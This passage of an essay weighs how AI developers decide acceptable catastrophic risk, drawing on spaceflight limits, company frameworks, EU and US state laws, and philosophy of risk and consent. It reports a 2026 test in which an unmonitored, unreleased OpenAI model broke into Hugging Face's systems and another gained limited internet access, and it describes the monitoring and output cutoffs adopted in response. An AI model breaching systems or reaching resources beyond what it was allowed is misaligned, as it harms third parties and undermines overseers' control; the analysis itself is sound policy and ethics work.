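A baseline with a fixed date would prevent this, and both companies use one in some of their thresholds. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice weapon maker against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic measures a model's value to a well-funded weapons team against what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023. But a company that justifies a release by pointing to its current rivals uses a baseline that rises with them.

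The argument for continuing is strongest if a rival would soon offer the same abilities with weaker safeguards, because the careful company would then lose its influence by stopping and barely reduce the risk to the public. But every developer can say this about the others. If the argument justifies one of them in going ahead, it justifies all of them, and the industry can reach a level of risk that none of its members would have chosen. A developer can reply that it is more careful than its rivals, but not every company that says this can be right.

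The argument also assumes that rivals would not slow down in response. One company's pause might make it easier for the rest to pause if they are racing mainly because they fear each other, but it might achieve almost nothing if they have their own reasons to continue. How rivals would respond probably differs between companies and over time, so a developer that relies on this argument ought to explain what its rivals could do and how soon. The argument is weak for a company with a long lead, because nobody else is about to create the same danger.

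Anthropic's policy includes some protection against abuse of the marginal risk argument. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the company justifies continuing partly by its marginal risk, the Risk Report must compare its models and precautions with those of its competitors. The report must also state the benefits of the company staying at the frontier and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This resembles the tiered approval of US space launches that carry nuclear systems, except that no numerical threshold determines when the higher body must be involved, and all the approvers are part of Anthropic's own governance.

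The *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Even so, a competitor's weak safeguards could lead OpenAI to adopt weaker safeguards than it once considered necessary.

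The FAA does not give rocket companies this option. A company whose launch would exceed the limit on expected casualties cannot get a licence by showing that a rival's rocket is more dangerous.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to regulating how companies decide. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers for each risk, usually in terms of a model's capabilities, and allow a safety margin. Unless it finds the risks acceptable, it must take further precautions before proceeding. The company chooses the tiers itself, and the code sets no maximum probability of harm.

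California's law, SB 53, focuses on disclosure. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that it lets companies design their own ways of managing risk and requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not limit how likely such an incident may be.

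A developer that breaks its own published framework in California can face a penalty of up to $1 million. This is an improvement because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Regulators would find it much harder to prove that a developer had broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable" than that it had exceeded a stated risk limit of 1 in 100,000.

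New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have let a court or regulator consider whether a company had accepted too much risk, though the bill did not say what probability was unreasonable. New York then agreed on a version much closer to California's. Illinois has also followed California, according to Ziosi. None of these laws sets a numerical limit equivalent to the FAA's 0.0001 expected casualties per launch.

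### Who stopped work in 2026

During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model is especially serious when safeguards depend on estimates of its abilities, because a model judged too weak to be dangerous may get less supervision.

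OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited this incident and the early results on Astra as signs of growing risk. The company paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and uses about 20% more computing power.

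In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's goals match what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It made this partial pause alone, although it had given up its promise to do so nine months earlier.

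This shows that a company can restrain itself without a binding rule. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate supports Anthropic's view that one company's pause achieves little, at least when it is this short. The pause could still be valuable if the company used it to fix a serious weakness.

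In all three cases, the company's own leaders announced the pause and its terms. They also decide when work resumes, which an aircraft maker cannot do when a regulator has grounded its planes. The companies had good reasons to stop, and OpenAI has described its incidents in some detail, but nobody outside the companies could have made them stop or kept them from restarting too early.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI appear to want more caution. Axios reported on November 24 that many no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Readers cannot tell from such reports how many employees hold each view, and some of those employees may know little about the safeguards. Still, people who work with the models every day are the nearest counterpart to the engineers at a launch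 review. Their doubts can reach the chief executive, but neither company's policy lets ordinary staff block a release.

Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this, because the model that broke in had not been released. A company can therefore accept a risk on the public's behalf months before launch, when it starts training a model or gives it to employees.

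### What is missing

Of the four questions to be answered in a spaceflight decision, the companies' procedures are most complete on who approves the risk and least complete on who consents to it.

| Question | What the companies have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is allowed? | Capability thresholds and words such as "acceptable" | A maximum probability for a stated harm |
| How large is the risk? | Tests of models and written assessments | A duty to publish the estimated probability of catastrophe |
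| Who agreed to it? | Terms of service for users, and public reports | Consent by, or on behalf of, everyone exposed |
| Who approved it? | Executives, with boards that oversee them or approve some decisions | An independent official who must concur |

The public does not consent directly to the risks from rockets or frontier AI. For rockets, NASA's Administrator consents on the public's behalf in some cases, and an elected legislature has given an agency the power to set limits for commercial launches. Among AI companies, Anthropic's Trust comes closest to this role, since its trustees are supposed to look beyond shareholders' interests. But the public did not choose the trustees, who normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it.

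Publishing a risk assessment is valuable, but it is closer to warning people than to asking their permission. A space tourist who reads the warning can stay on the ground. Someone who reads a Risk Report and finds the danger too great can cancel their subscription, but would still be exposed if the model helped someone else start an epidemic.

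## When it is permissible to expose people to risk without their consent

Everyone exposes other people to risks they have not agreed to. A driver could kill a pedestrian. Someone making toast could start a fire that spreads to the flat next door, although *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* puts the chance of killing a neighbour this way at around one in billions. People don't ask for their neighbours' consent before making toast, and few think they should.

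### Driving and Russian roulette

If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk of death without their consent, driving would violate the rights of everyone near the road. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* is named for this problem, since such a right would rule out ordinary activities.

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. Five times out of six, nothing happens and the stranger never finds out. If people have a right only against actual harm, the man violates nobody's rights in those cases, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that ends without harm a "pure risk". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that a pure risk can still wrong the person exposed to it.

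In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be for taking that chance not to be a violation itself. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder cites Nozick on how hard the question is and finds that later philosophers have offered little more than sketches of an answer.

Whether it is permissible to expose someone to a risk seems to depend on the reason for taking it as well as its size. Suppose someone fires a revolver with a billion chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger for fun. This is about as dangerous as making toast, but most people would still object. A right against only large risks would not explain their objection.

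Luck matters less to whether a risk is permissible. In her essay "Imposing Risks", Thomson imagines turning on her stove and, by a freak accident, causing her neighbour's death. She concludes that it was permissible to turn on the stove, although she ought not to have caused the death. Critics reply that both cannot be true, since she caused the death by turning on the stove. But they agree with her that a terrible result does not make an ordinary risk impermissible, just as a harmless result does not excuse the man with the revolver.

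Releasing a frontier AI model is harder to judge than making toast or playing Russian roulette with someone else's life. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Its developer would have a far better reason for imposing the risk than the man with the revolver, and would put each person in much less danger, but would endanger eight billion people at once.

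### Weighing the benefits

One answer is to add up the expected benefits and harms and go ahead if the benefits are larger. This permits driving, which is useful to a great many people, and forbids roulette, which is useful to nobody. It also permits the invented release. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, so the release comes out 92,000 lives ahead. It would stay ahead until the chance of disaster reached

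100,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80,000.

This calculation ignores who gains and who loses. As *Risk Ethics* explains, it makes no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose. It also implies that a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. For example, a broadcaster could justify playing Russian roulette on sleeping strangers if enough viewers enjoyed watching.

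The answer also depends on whether future generations count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If extinction means losing all of them, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives. The release would then have an expected net loss of billions of lives, rather than the net gain of 92,000 calculated for people alive today. Häggström, who recounts this calculation, has some sympathy for it but considers it unnecessary when the people in danger include everyone alive today.

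### Paying for the risk

Another approach is to keep the right against risk but let people infringe it if they pay compensation. The person making toast would owe the neighbour almost nothing, while a quarry that blasted rock beside a village might owe a lot. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* treats compensation as a condition for justifying routine activities that are risky but beneficial. Spaceflight already works partly this way, since a country that launches a rocket has to pay for the damage the rocket does abroad.

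If an AI model killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A developer could instead pay people in advance. Suppose the average person would accept $10 to face a one-in-a-million risk of death. The developer would owe the world's 8 billion people $80 billion for a single release that carried this risk, though it could perhaps pay part of that sum in free services or cheap medicines.

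But $10 is what people might ask to accept a risk to their own lives if their families would survive. They might want far more for a risk that included their children. Someone who would refuse at any price would still be given the money and exposed to the risk.

Philosophers disagree about whether people exposed to a risk are owed compensation if the disaster never happens. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* argues that a risk is not itself a harm. If people deserve compensation only for harm, an AI developer would owe nothing if the disaster didn't happen, and if it happened and killed everyone, no one would be left to compensate.

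### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rejects adding up small gains to outweigh one person's large loss. It holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to every individual, so the aim is to keep the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example that a contractualist would save Ann from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

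It is less clear what a contractualist should do when nobody knows who will lose. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) argues for judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, as James Lenman had done. Others judge it by the outcomes. Frick's main example, as Rüger presents it, is a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What it does | Rank by prospects | Rank by outcomes |
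|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but leaves each with a paralysed leg | Second | Best |
| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | Best | Worse than vaccine 1 |
| 3 | Leaves 999,000 children in full health, but 1,000 children whose names are known die | Worst | Worse than vaccine 1 |

Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 then has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for vaccine 1. A doctor who cared about only one child would choose vaccine 2. Frick argues that the doctor should make the same choice for a million children, because it is the best choice for each of them. If a child dies, the doctor can truthfully tell the parents that vaccine 2 was also the best choice for their child.

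Someone who judges by outcomes would choose vaccine 1, because vaccine 2 would kill about 1,000 children and is practically certain to kill at least one. That child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But judging by outcomes also treats vaccines 2 and 3 as about equally bad, even though the 1,000 children who die under vaccine 3 are particular children who had no chance of surviving.

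Rüger objects that Frick's approach gives too much weight to ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces a bystander to choose his target. The villain will shoot either at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the hostages. Rüger rates life after such an injury at 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the box with ordinary glass, a contractualist would protect her.

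Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's prospects are worth

25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

if the villain shoots at the weak box, and

25/26 × 9.5 + 1/26 × 10 ≈ 9.52

if he shoots at the others. Frick's approach therefore lets him kill the hostage in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why covering the glass should make that acceptable. A defender could reply that the hostages would choose the same thing for themselves, but then it would be better to ask them.

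John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that judging by prospects fits many public health decisions but may not provide a complete ethics of risk. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

Contractualism is surprisingly lenient about the AI release. Saving 100,000 lives among eight billion people reduces the average person's risk of death by 1 in 80,000, which is more than 12 times the risk that the release adds. The gains would be uneven. A patient with an untreatable cancer might gain decades of life, while a healthy farmer who lives far from any clinic might gain nothing. But the patient has the stronger complaint, because the patient would lose a good chance of survival without the release, while the farmer would bear a one-in-a-million risk with it. A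 contractualist may not add up the complaints of everyone in the farmer's position to outweigh the patient's.

Judging a risk by each person's own chance of harm seems to miss what is special about extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing the farmer alone gives the farmer almost the same complaint as a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Judging by outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Vaccine 2 is practically certain to have a victim, whereas the release would almost certainly have none. If unlikely victims count in full, everyday acts such as making toast are again forbidden, and if they count in proportion to their probability, the release looks harmless. A contractualist could point out that people who die along with everyone else also lose whatever they hoped would outlast them. That strengthens each person's complaint, but it is hard to say by how much.

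### Sharing the risk fairly

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them by others. This right can be overridden if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to use the roads, whereas the sleeping stranger gets nothing in return for the risk imposed by the man with the revolver.

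This condition is stricter than Frick's because it must hold for each exposed person. The cancer patient's large gain cannot make up for the farmer's lack of one. The developer would have to change the arrangement so that the farmer also benefited overall, for example by helping to bring the new medicines to remote areas.

A developer could instead claim that the relevant system is technological progress as a whole. The farmer may have survived childhood thanks to a vaccine whose development put other people at risk. There is some truth in this, but a system that broad could excuse almost anything, including a rocket company dropping debris on a village. The argument also does not establish whether the system is equitable.

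Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes identifying who bears a risk, who benefits and who decides, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A clear example is a factory owner who decides and profits but lives upwind of the smoke. The head of an AI company is in a less suspicious position, because extinction would also kill the company's staff and their families, which is a real incentive to be careful. But the head of the company also stands to gain far more money and influence than most people do, and might reasonably accept a risk for those rewards that someone not offered them would refuse.

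### Risk at someone else's discretion

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother complained. Maheshwari and Nyholm recount that companies had moved such tests to Arizona partly to avoid California's stricter safety rules, and that nobody had to consult the residents.

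Maheshwari and Nyholm think that the family's complaint is about domination as well as danger. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will and with impunity. For example, Pettit (2026) holds in *Domination and Subordination* that a slave with a kind master remains completely unfree however much latitude the master allows, because the master could withdraw it. Similarly, the boy's safety depended on decisions that his family could neither influence nor escape. Maheshwari and Nyholm would therefore extend Hansson's condition to require that the system of risk-taking not involve domination.

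This explains why the roulette was wrong even if the gun doesn't fire. It also applies to an early case in which a few people risked everyone's life. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström describes a report that found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. By then the project had already carried out the test. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in one sense nobody was in danger. But the people in charge did not know that, and the rest of the world had no chance to object.

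Awkwardly, playing frisbee in a park might also count as domination on this view, since the players put passers-by at slight risk without asking. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that any domination there is minor and that the benefits can outweigh it. Laborde, in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, also takes probability into account, arguing that people are unfree when they face a risk of arbitrary interference. But once benefits and probabilities are considered, domination alone cannot settle every case.

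AI developers' power over the public is less absolute than a master's. California can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, and employees can object or resign. But no law limits the probability of catastrophe that a company may accept, and the public cannot escape the risk by moving away. The complaint about domination is therefore strong, and it applies even if the developer is careful and the model turns out to be safe.

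The theory sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. An elected body that answered to everyone exposed could approve a one-in-ten chance of extinction without dominating them, and the decision would still be appalling. The theory is also hard to apply to the more than two billion children who would share the risk from a frontier model, because Pettit developed it for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that it can be wrong to endanger a child, or someone's dog, for reasons other than domination, such as a duty of care.

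### How much more risk people accept by choice

People generally tolerate more danger when they have chosen it. Chauncey Starr tried to measure the difference in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society's past behaviour revealed what it found acceptable. He used accident records to estimate deaths per hour of exposure for various activities, and compared these with the money people spent on each activity or the income it brought them. For the same benefit, people seemed willing to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones.

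The US risk limits for crews during ascent and for the public differ by the factor Starr gave. This may well be a coincidence, and his figure would be a poor reason to set the limits that far apart.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis with the same data. His line for involuntary risks was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had not assigned any benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the graph was arbitrary. He had put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen found that another reasonable method gave about $100. When they left out natural hazards and fitted new lines to the data, the lines for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed. The ratio of accepted voluntary risk to accepted involuntary risk therefore depended on the level of benefit,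 and Otway and Cohen considered any single figure speculative. They still thought that choice and personal control played an important part in which risks people accept.

A group of psychologists in Oregon later tested Starr's approach by asking people directly. In a study published in 1978, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought that the existing risks were too high. This undermines Starr's central assumption, because people may live with a risk only because they don't know about it or have no practical way to avoid it. When asked what level of risk they would accept, the participants did tend to allow more where they saw more benefit, though other qualities of a risk also affected their answers. The sample was small and unusual, so the study is weak evidence of what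 the public as a whole would accept, but it is enough to show that people can live with a risk they don't approve of.

Starr believed that society had learned through trial, error and correction how to balance benefits against deaths acceptably. Car makers could add seat belts after studying thousands of crashes. Nobody could correct an error that killed everyone, so past experience is a particularly weak guide to how much risk of extinction people would tolerate.

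### Why everyone cannot have a veto

If choice matters so much, the natural solution is to ask everyone at risk for their consent, as medicine already does with patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that one patient can veto a treatment even when many expert doctors recommend it.

A patient who refuses an operation decides only for themselves, but if an AI release required everyone's consent, one person's refusal would decide for everybody. If one person in ten million refused, there would be about 800 refusals worldwide, each enough to stop the release. Even a nearly perfect vaccine against a deadly disease might not get unanimous consent. Häggström, drawing on Hansson, concludes that individual vetoes would effectively ban any project that affects many people, and would have prevented much of the progress that made the world richer. But Hansson also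 argues that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

The closest comparison may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect sunlight and affect the whole planet. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, points out that obtaining everyone's explicit consent would be practically impossible. Nobody can ask the future generations who would also be affected. Even people who said yes might not have agreed freely, since they could not opt out of the new climate.

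Vetoing a risky project can also harm people. A government that blocked geoengineering might leave people elsewhere to die in heatwaves. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) use this kind of reasoning in *Earned Consent* to argue that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and that others can sometimes override a refusal. In the invented AI example, one healthy person's refusal could lead to the deaths of 100,000 patients who never agreed to that outcome.

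Frontier AI poses a further difficulty because nobody can fully explain the risk. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* considers systems that change how they work after people have agreed to use them, so that users cannot know what they are agreeing to. It notes that people face similar ignorance in other situations and still seem able to give informed consent, so the problem may be surmountable. But patients considering an operation can learn how earlier patients fared, while no one can learn from earlier cases of a model taking control of the world, because there have been none.

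Häggström thinks AI companies need democratic consent from the population as a whole before going ahead, partly because AI would transform work and society even if it never killed anyone. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Collective consent of this kind would not satisfy Hansson's definition, since the losing side would still be exposed to the risk. But they would at least have had a vote, which a developer's risk report does not give them.

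### What people would have agreed to

Some philosophers try to avoid the veto by looking for consent that nobody has to give explicitly. Wong discusses two versions of this.

The argument from implied consent infers that people agree to a risk from the risks they already accept. Someone who drives to work every day, for example, may also accept other risks of the same size. Starr's method depends on a similar inference. But a driver gets something specific in return and can take the train instead, so driving reveals little about that person's attitude to AI. Wong adds that this approach gives great power to the experts who decide which risks are comparable. AI companies could cite the many people who already use their products as evidence of consent. But using a chatbot to write an email is hardly agreement to a risk of extinction, and billions of other people have not done even that.

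Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for instance if they were rational, well informed and unable to tailor the rules to their own advantage. It is useful when nobody can give actual consent. Surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims because nearly all of them would want to live. The same reasoning can apply to small children and future generations. It also denies a veto to anyone who refuses out of spite or in the hope of a payment.

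It can also rule out a release. The developer would have to explain why the cancer patient and the healthy farmer should both accept the release if neither knew in advance which of the two they would be. Given the invented numbers, both might well accept, since the release improves the average person's chances. They might refuse if a slower release offered most of the benefit with much less danger.

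Hypothetical consent is weak because nobody has actually agreed to anything. If a release would be reasonable for everyone, that is a reason in its favour, but calling it consent adds little. Wong also notes that reasonable people have different ideas of a good life. Some would welcome a world in which machines did most of the work and made most of the discoveries, while others would consider it a disaster even if it were perfectly safe. An imagined agreement between them will therefore tend to reflect the values of whoever imagines it.

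A surgeon can presume the consent of an unconscious patient who cannot be asked, but not once the patient wakes up. Most of the eight billion people exposed to frontier AI are old enough to have an opinion and able to give it. A developer that relies on what they would say has to explain why it does not try to ask them.

### Lives lost by waiting

The best argument for going ahead without everyone's consent is that waiting can also kill people. If a year's delay would cause the 100,000 deaths in the invented example, the developer cannot treat delay as a safe choice. Saving lives is a stronger reason to proceed without consent here than in a clinic, because a competent adult who refuses treatment mainly gives up their own chance to live, while a ban on a useful model would also deny that chance to people who wanted it.

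The argument is stronger if AI could prevent other catastrophes that might kill everyone. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this case for accepting some risk of extinction from AI. Suppose a model adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction but helps detect new diseases early, which removes a two-in-a-million chance of extinction from a pandemic. Even someone who cared only about human survival would then have a reason to release it. The farmer and future generations would also gain.

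Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and an AI developer would be responsible for deaths its model caused in a way that it is not responsible for deaths from cancer. This makes it harder to justify a release that is expected to save only slightly more people than it kills. The argument is less persuasive when the release is expected to save far more, and few people would let 100,000 patients die to avoid a negligible risk to everyone else.

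The other reply is that the developer has to compare the release with its best alternative, which may be a later release or a less capable model built only for medical research. In the invented example, a year of safety work would be worth 100,000 lives if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. A reduction that large would be impossible if the chance was only 1 in a million to begin with. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, however, halving it would prevent four million expected deaths.

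People outside the company also have to consider that its estimate may be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that experts often overlook this possibility, although for everyone else it may be the largest part of the danger. Suppose that the developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis is badly mistaken and the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then at least

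0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000,

which comes to 800,000 expected deaths. On those numbers the release would cost eight times as many lives as it saved, and a year spent checking the analysis could be well worth the delay.

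## What numerical ceiling could apply to frontier AI

An AI regulator could copy a risk ceiling from spaceflight. The result would depend greatly on which ceiling it chose, at least if the harm were the death of all eight billion people alive.

### Three spaceflight limits applied to extinction

NASA requires the risk of losing a crew on a space station mission to be no higher than 1 in 270. If an AI developer could take the same chance with everyone's life, the expected number of deaths would be

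8,000,000,000 / 270 ≈ 30 million.

The FAA's limit for any one member of the public, one in a million per launch, would bring this down to 8,000. The FAA's collective limit fixes the expected number of casualties at 0.0001 per launch, so the probability has to follow from it:

0.0001 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 80 trillion.

The loosest of these ceilings allows about 300 billion times as much risk as the strictest.

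The rules differ because they have different purposes. NASA's limit covers a handful of volunteers and is meant to make engineers improve a vehicle that will be dangerous regardless. The FAA's individual limit stops a company from putting a few people near the launch pad in much more danger than everyone else. Its collective limit caps the total harm from accidents that usually threaten only a few people at a time.

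A rocket company has to meet both of the FAA's limits, so the stricter one determines how much risk is allowed. If everyone exposed faces the same risk, the collective limit is stricter than the individual limit once more than 100 people are exposed, because 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001. With eight billion people exposed, it is 80 million times stricter, so applying only the one-in-a-million individual limit to AI leaves out the stricter limit.

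*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that many regulators in other industries limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, but that they disagree about accidents with many victims. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the maximum acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000 a year, and for one that kills 100 it is 1 in 10 million. Ten times the deaths makes the limit 100 times stricter. For eight billion deaths, the same formula would allow a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, far below even the 1 in 80 trillion. But the formula is for reactor accidents, and nobody has to accept it so far outside its normal range.

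### Compton's three in a million

The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the Manhattan Project, may have been the first person to name a ceiling for a risk to everyone. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million. According to Buck, he said calculations had put the chance slightly lower.

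Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that anyone ever made such a calculation. The physicists' report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere contains no probability and no results from which a reader could calculate one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

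Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article. Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the most he could accept, during a war in which Germany might get a bomb. With today's population, that risk would mean 24,000 expected deaths. Even if Compton meant it, the ceiling protected nobody, because there was no real estimate of the risk to compare with it.

### The dispute over colliders

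Kent's main subject is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more strangelets until they consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of these collisions, and astronomers do not see stars turning into strange matter.

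One group concluded from observations of stars that the chance of a sudden catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, a bound it called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public.

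The bound was only an upper limit, and the true risk may well have been zero. But Kent thinks that when a bound is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. The same test would suit AI. A developer that can show only that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 should have to compare that figure with the ceiling, even if it believes the risk is much lower.

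The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replies that people and governments are normally averse to risk, so a small chance of killing six billion people should count as at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Anyone who wants to count the deaths for less therefore has to justify doing so, though the philosophical dispute about tiny probabilities remains unsettled. The second group of physicists had also described its bounds as comfortable, but withdrew that description after Kent criticised it.

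Kent derives a ceiling from British guidelines on nuclear waste, which limit some unlikely events to one in a million a year. Kent assumes that such an event would kill about five people. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the limit for killing everyone would have to be

5 × 0.000001 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year,

or roughly 1 in a million billion. If future generations count, Kent's figure falls to 10⁻²². Kent concedes that even the first of these may be too strict once the benefits of research are included. That concession matters more for AI, which could save many more lives than a collider.

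### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

The computer scientist Stuart Russell derives a looser figure from the risk accepted for nuclear reactors. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. That comes to between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year.

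Russell sets the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a nuclear meltdown. That factor is a judgement, and it is generous to AI companies because extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown. Russell also says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

Russell's range happens to match a common estimate of the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Some physicists have proposed using that natural risk as a ceiling, arguing that a smaller added risk hardly changes humanity's prospects. Kent rejects this "asteroid test" because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that natural causes kill many more.

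### Aaronson's 2%

By far the highest of the proposed figures comes from Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, written in 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admits that his own "might be as high as 0.02", which would mean 160 million expected deaths.

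Häggström presents the 2% as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. Aaronson's original claim is narrower. He would accept that risk in return for a particular benefit, which includes learning what preceded the Big Bang, and few AI releases will offer that. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson separately estimates a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He gives a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity, and so favours continuing "with extreme caution".

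| Origin of the figure | Highest probability that everyone dies | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for answers to the greatest questions | 1 in 50, once | 160 million |
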